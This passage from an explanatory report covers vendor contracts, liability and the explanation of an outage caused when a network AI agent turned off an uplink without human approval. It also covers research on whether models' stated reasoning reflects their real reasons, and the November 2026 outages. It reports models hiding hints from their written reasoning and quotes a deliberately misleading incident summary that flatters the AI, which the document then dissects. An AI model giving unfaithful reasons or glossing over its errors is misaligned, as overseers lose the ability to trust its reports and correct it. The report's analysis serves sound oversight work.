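An operator can fulfil many of these duties only if its vendor cooperates. CellStream warns that an operator may lose practical control of its network if it can't examine the agent's reasoning or move it to another system. Operators can best prevent this before they sign the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale.

The contract should list the logs that the vendor holds, including prompts, responses, tool calls and controller records, and entitle the company to a complete copy in a usable format. The company also needs a deadline for urgent requests, such as four hours after it reports an outage, and a promise that the vendor will preserve the relevant logs during an investigation. Vendors may refuse to disclose their system instructions because competitors could copy them. A reasonable compromise is for the vendor to record the version used for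 each change and show the text to an independent investigator after a serious outage.

The contract should cover notice of model updates in similar detail. It could require 30 days' notice of a new model, access to both versions during that time, and the right to keep the agent in dry-run mode until testing is complete. Urgent security fixes need an exception that allows same-day notice. The vendor may rent the model from another company and receive little warning of updates, so the buyer should ask what notice that company has promised. The vendor should also give notice of changes to the agent's prompt or tools, because these can alter its behaviour as much as a new model can.

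Limits on liability usually leave most of the loss with the customer. Suppose the agent costs €60,000 a year, the contract caps damages at one year's fees, and an outage costs the company €400,000. The company could recover 15% of its loss at most, and perhaps nothing if the contract excludes lost revenue, as many do. It could negotiate a higher cap, but a vendor is unlikely to accept unlimited liability for networks it didn't design. The company should also ask its insurer whether the policy covers changes that no person approved.

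It would be better for the vendor to guarantee specific behaviour that the logs can prove, such as never acting outside the allow list and never changing a protected interface, than to promise that the agent will "operate reliably", which is hard to enforce. The contract can set a higher liability cap for breaking those guarantees. The 02:14 change would not have broken either guarantee, because the company had allowed the action and hadn't protected the uplink.

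The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate individuals for harm such as injury or damage to private property. A company can't use them to recover sales lost to a change no one approved.

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, including the model, to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines. Buyers of ordinary network agents have no such right, but they can ask for similar terms. Financial firms are in a stronger position under DORA, which requires their contracts to include help from the supplier during incidents and, for services that support critical functions, rights to inspect and audit. The financial firm remains fully responsible for its own compliance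 regardless of the contract's terms.

Buyers should also look for a clause that forbids safety-critical use. Under the AI Act, a company that repurposes an ordinary AI system for a high-risk use becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original vendor normally has to share documentation and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A customer that overlooked the clause could then have to document a system whose workings it can't see.

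## Explaining automated changes to people who run the business

The network operations manager is accountable for the agent's changes, mostly to people with no networking experience. After the 02:14 outage, the chief executive will want to know what it cost, customers will want to know whether they need to pay again, and an auditor will want to know why nobody approved the change. The manager can answer some of these questions from the audit trail, but others need evidence from elsewhere.

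| Question | What the audit trail contains | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The change, its time and the load on both links | Which customers it affected |
| What did it cost? | How long the link was off | Payment records, refunds and staff time |
| Why did the system do it? | The measurements, the rules and the model's stated reason | Replays that test the stated reason |
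| Could a person have prevented it? | Whether anyone approved the change or received an alert | A judgement about what an engineer would have noticed |
| Will it happen again? | Which rules have changed since | Tests of the new rules |

Industry averages are a poor guide to the cost of a particular outage. Phillips (2026), in *From automated response to reasoning*, cites an average of $15,000 per minute of downtime, from research by Cisco's subsidiary Splunk. Suppose engineers restored the uplink at 03:30, after 76 minutes. At the average rate, the outage would have cost $1.14 million. But suppose the payment log shows only 400 attempts in that time, of which 44 failed. About 1% fail on a normal night, so roughly four of the 44 would have failed anyway. Customers completed 29 of the 44 later, and the other 15 averaged €80, so the company lost at most €1,200 in sales, which may be less than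 the cost of the engineers' time.

An engineer would probably have refused the change, and so prevented the outage, only if they had known the backup's capacity.

### Whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

The model's stated reason for disabling the uplink was that an optic was failing and a healthy backup existed. Researchers call such reasoning faithful if it produced the decision. They often test this by asking a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a suggested answer. When the hint changes the model's choice, they check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

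In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. For hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with people, the average rate was 53.9%. A network agent might therefore follow an engineer's note that "1/7 is probably dying" without mentioning it.

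A company that logs only a model's final answer loses the more informative "thinking" text that the model writes before answering. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking text but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though answers are also shorter and leave out a lot.

These percentages are rough. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Quiz questions also differ from network faults. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes contrary evidence from an experiment that intervened in models' internal processing during arithmetic and found that the written steps of larger models did help cause their answers. Both results could be right, since a model may need written steps for a long sum but not for a multiple-choice question.

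*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) found that agents carried out the decisions they stated but failed to draw correct conclusions from their own reasoning, so that step may be their weak point. The measured mismatch between statements and actions varied about tenfold depending on whether the decision was identified by a crude text search or by an explicit label, so an agent should write its decision in a fixed field. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) adds that an agent's reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications that had no effect on the outcome.

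A manager explaining an automated change should write "the model gave this reason" instead of "the agent did it because". A claim about the cause needs a test, such as adding the backup's capacity to the prompt and running it again.

### Tools that read a model's internal activity

Some tools try to bypass a model's stated reasons by translating its internal activity into words or labelled concepts. They have helped researchers find hidden behaviours deliberately trained into a model. In *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether three such tools also help to explain ordinary behaviour.

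In one study, an AI agent read a conversation with a model and predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools tested improved its predictions for either of the two models. The tools' output usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. One tool's output identified that part of the prompt as the cause of the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit did change the behaviour.

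Editing the prompt and running the model again was much more informative. In one case, a model misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed two misleading parameters. A full investigation cost $1 to $2. The tools also need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its model from a provider usually doesn't have. For now, replaying the prompt with one change is the more practical way to explain an agent's decision.

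### Outages without a simple story

*From Features to Actions* (2026) points out that an explanation of an agent has to cover a sequence of actions and tool calls, not just one output. When agents make thousands of changes a week, the bad ones may have no common cause. Suppose agents make an average of 20 bad changes a week, at random times. In about 40% of weeks, at least one day will have six or more by chance, which is more than twice the daily average. An executive who asks what went wrong on Tuesday may not like hearing that the day's bad changes were unrelated, but that could be the right answer.

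Other failures happen only when several causes coincide. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) explains how the company's email service failed on 12 November. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the email gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. These conditions would normally have been harmless together, but a hidden Windows defect made heavily loaded servers stop responding. A manager told only that maintenance caused the outage, or only that a Windows bug did, would have a partly true explanation and would fix only part of the problem.

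Short summaries can also leave out the facts that made a decision look sensible. The 02:14 change can be described as "the agent turned off a working link", which makes the agent look absurd, or as "the agent turned off a faulty link", which makes it look blameless. A fair summary needs to mention the packet errors, the working backup and the backup's capacity.

### What to report instead

The manager can always explain the rules the agent ran under, because people wrote them and ordinary software enforced them. For example, the rule "The software may turn off a faulty link if another link is working" is short, accurate and easy to question. A payments manager might ask whether the other link has enough capacity.

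For routine changes, totals and exceptions are more useful than descriptions of individual changes. A weekly report might state that the agents made 2,000 changes, that one interrupted payments, and that about 15 were probably bad, based on reviewers' samples. The estimate matters because a report that lists only known failures makes the results look better when nobody checks for others.

Executives also need to know what would have happened without the change. Engineers could rerun the 02:14 traffic in an emulated copy of the network with the faulty uplink left on. If payments in the copy fail no more often than usual, the change did more harm than the fault. The same comparison prevents the agent from getting too much credit. If 30% of stuck camera ports recover by themselves within ten minutes, an agent credited with repairing 100 ports helped about 70. A team can measure the recovery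 rate by leaving a few harmless faults alone for ten minutes.

Finally, the report should give a confidence level for each claim. In *The Agentic Network*, Kinney (2026) writes that Cisco includes confidence scoring among the foundations of trust in autonomous networks. A score is useful only if changes scored at 90% turn out well about 90% of the time. For the outage, the manager could say that about 40 extra payments failed, probably between 36 and 43. The estimate is a range because the number of payments that fail on a normal night varies.

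The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should provide evidence or reasons for its outputs (explanation), in a form its audience understands (meaningful), and the reasons should correctly reflect how it reached the output (explanation accuracy). It should also operate only under the conditions its designers intended and only when it has enough confidence in its output (knowledge limits). The principles are also a useful test of what a manager reports about automated changes.

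| What the manager reports | Explanation | Meaningful | Explanation accuracy | Knowledge limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and limits | Yes | Yes, in plain words | Yes for the rule check, no for the model's choice | Only if it lists what the agent does not check |
| Totals and exceptions | No reasons for single changes | Yes | Not tested | Partly, because exceptions show where the agent fails |
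| Comparison with no change | Shows the effect, not the reason | Yes | Only with replays of the prompt | No |
| Confidence | No reasons | Yes, if it uses numbers | Discourages overclaiming | Partly |

None of the four is enough alone, and even together they don't fully satisfy the last principle. A manager can admit uncertainty the next morning, but the agent had already acted at 02:14 without the capacity figure it needed. Only a rule that stops the agent when it lacks necessary data would prevent this.

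### Two notes about the same outage

This 120-word note for executives covers all five questions. It assumes that the team has since added a capacity check and a payment test.

> Between 02:14 and 03:30 on 12 November, about 40 more payments failed than on a normal night. Lost sales were at most €1,200. Our AI network software turned off a faulty link without human approval, as its rules allowed. The rules did not require it to check whether the backup link could carry the traffic, and the backup could not. An engineer would probably have done the same unless they knew the backup's capacity. We are fairly confident this was the cause because payments recovered within seconds after we restored the link. The software must now check capacity first, and a payment test follows every such change. The new rule made no mistakes in tests on 60 past faults, but other faults could still interrupt payments.

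An auditor would also need the incident number to find the full record. Customers mainly need to know whether a failed payment went through. Any legally required report to a regulator needs its own wording.

The next version is easier to read and contains some true statements, but it is misleading.

> At 02:14 our AI detected that a link was about to fail. It had also detected a healthy backup, so it took the link offline to protect customers. It resolved the fault in nine seconds, faster than any engineer could. A coincidence that nobody could have prevented then slowed some payments. The AI gets more than 99% of its changes right. We have updated it, so this will not happen again.

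| Phrase | Why it misleads |
|---|---|
| "realised", "to protect customers" | It gives the software motives that no record supports |
| "about to fail" | The link was losing 5 packets in 100,000, which does not show that it would soon fail |
| "because it knew" | It treats the model's stated reason as the cause, and leaves out the backup's size |
| "resolved the fault in nine seconds" | The agent sent its command in nine seconds, but that command started the outage |
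| "unlucky coincidence", "slowed" | The overload followed directly from the change, and payments failed |
| "nobody could have prevented" | A capacity check or a payment test could have |
| "more than 99%" | The average includes camera ports, while about 10% of risky changes were bad |
| "will not happen again" | Sixty clean tests are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 5% |

### The outages of November 2026

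In the week from 12 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email, US air traffic, several banks, United Airlines and an internal network at the National Security Agency. Walker (2026) reported in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that people online quickly blamed AI agents. Experts saw no sign of hacking, and none of the organisations' explanations involves an AI agent changing network settings by itself. But the organisations had to explain complicated failures to a worried public before they understood them, and a company whose agent has just caused an outage would be in a similar position.

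On Friday 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country for over four hours. The stop disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to CNA's *L3Harris blames router 'incompatibility' in US ground stop* (2026). That evening, reporters asked whether SMART, the FAA's new AI system, was responsible. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy replied, "There's no possible way SMART would have impacted what happened" (Ryan, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). He said that SMART only gives recommendations and has no connection to two of the FAA's air traffic systems.

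An organisation can sometimes rule out a suspect before it knows the cause by showing that the suspect had no access to the failed equipment. Duffy's argument had a gap because the failure was in the telecommunications network, not in either system Duffy named, but later findings support its conclusion. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was more careful that evening, saying investigators had found no evidence of an attack or AI interference but were still working. By Monday, Mullin was suggesting that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing to the outages.

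The explanation of the ground stop took more than two weeks to develop. *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade* (Berger and Rose, 2026) reported that officials first pointed to work by the contractor L3Harris at a remote site. L3Harris initially said that it took the disruption "seriously" and had moved over 70% of the network from copper to fibre (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). On 30 November, L3Harris (2026) blamed a flood of messages on the network, caused by an incompatibility between two types of router and made worse by a recent fibre upgrade.

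A day later, FAA chief Bryan Bedford told Congress that a technician had forced through a router installation on a faulty fibre line, which set off a cascade on a backup copper line (NPR, *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop*, 2026). HPE, which made one of the devices, said the device had worked "exactly as it was configured" (Burke, *L3Harris Technologies*, 2026). These accounts can all be true, but each organisation emphasised a part of the cause outside its own work, so a full explanation requires all three.

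The best-known explanation of the other outages came from a *Washington Sun* report citing three unnamed people. They said bank executives and the NSA had told Congress that rushed patches for flaws found by AI had overwhelmed their systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, notes that the report was unverified but describes a real increase in patching. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October, up from about 170 a year earlier. According to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked badly applied patches to the NSA and bank outages.

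Crosscheck's fact-check *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026) rated the claim misleading because official explanations contradicted it. The contradiction may be weaker than it looks for JPMorgan Chase, because the bank blamed an internal software bug and a rushed patch can introduce one.

| Outage | What the organisations have said | What is reported or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | A hidden Windows defect, exposed by three ordinary conditions | No major dispute, though outsiders depend on Microsoft's account |
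| US ground stop | A router installation flooded the network with messages | How much the technician, the routers and the faulty line each contributed |
| JPMorgan Chase | An internal software bug | Whether a rushed patch introduced it |
| NSA internal network | A statement that Crosscheck counts as contradicting the patch report | Whether a badly applied patch caused the failure |

If the patch report is right, AI found the flaws and organisations applied the fixes too hastily. Tangermann (2026) explains this in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, but the headline says that AI "caused the massive outages". Someone who read only the headline would probably picture an AI system breaking the banks' computers.

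The timing also made a common cause seem likely. Walker reports that the outage tracker Downdetector received nearly 6 million US problem reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. Yet there had been only three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five. Early suspicions have been wrong before. In 2023, people feared a cyberattack when an FAA system failure grounded flights, but the FAA later found that contract workers had deleted critical files.

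Microsoft handled the uncertainty by publishing a preliminary report on 15 November and a final one on 20 November, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. A company explaining an agent's change could likewise publish the times and effects on the first day, list the causes it has ruled out and explain how it ruled them out, and give a date for the next version.
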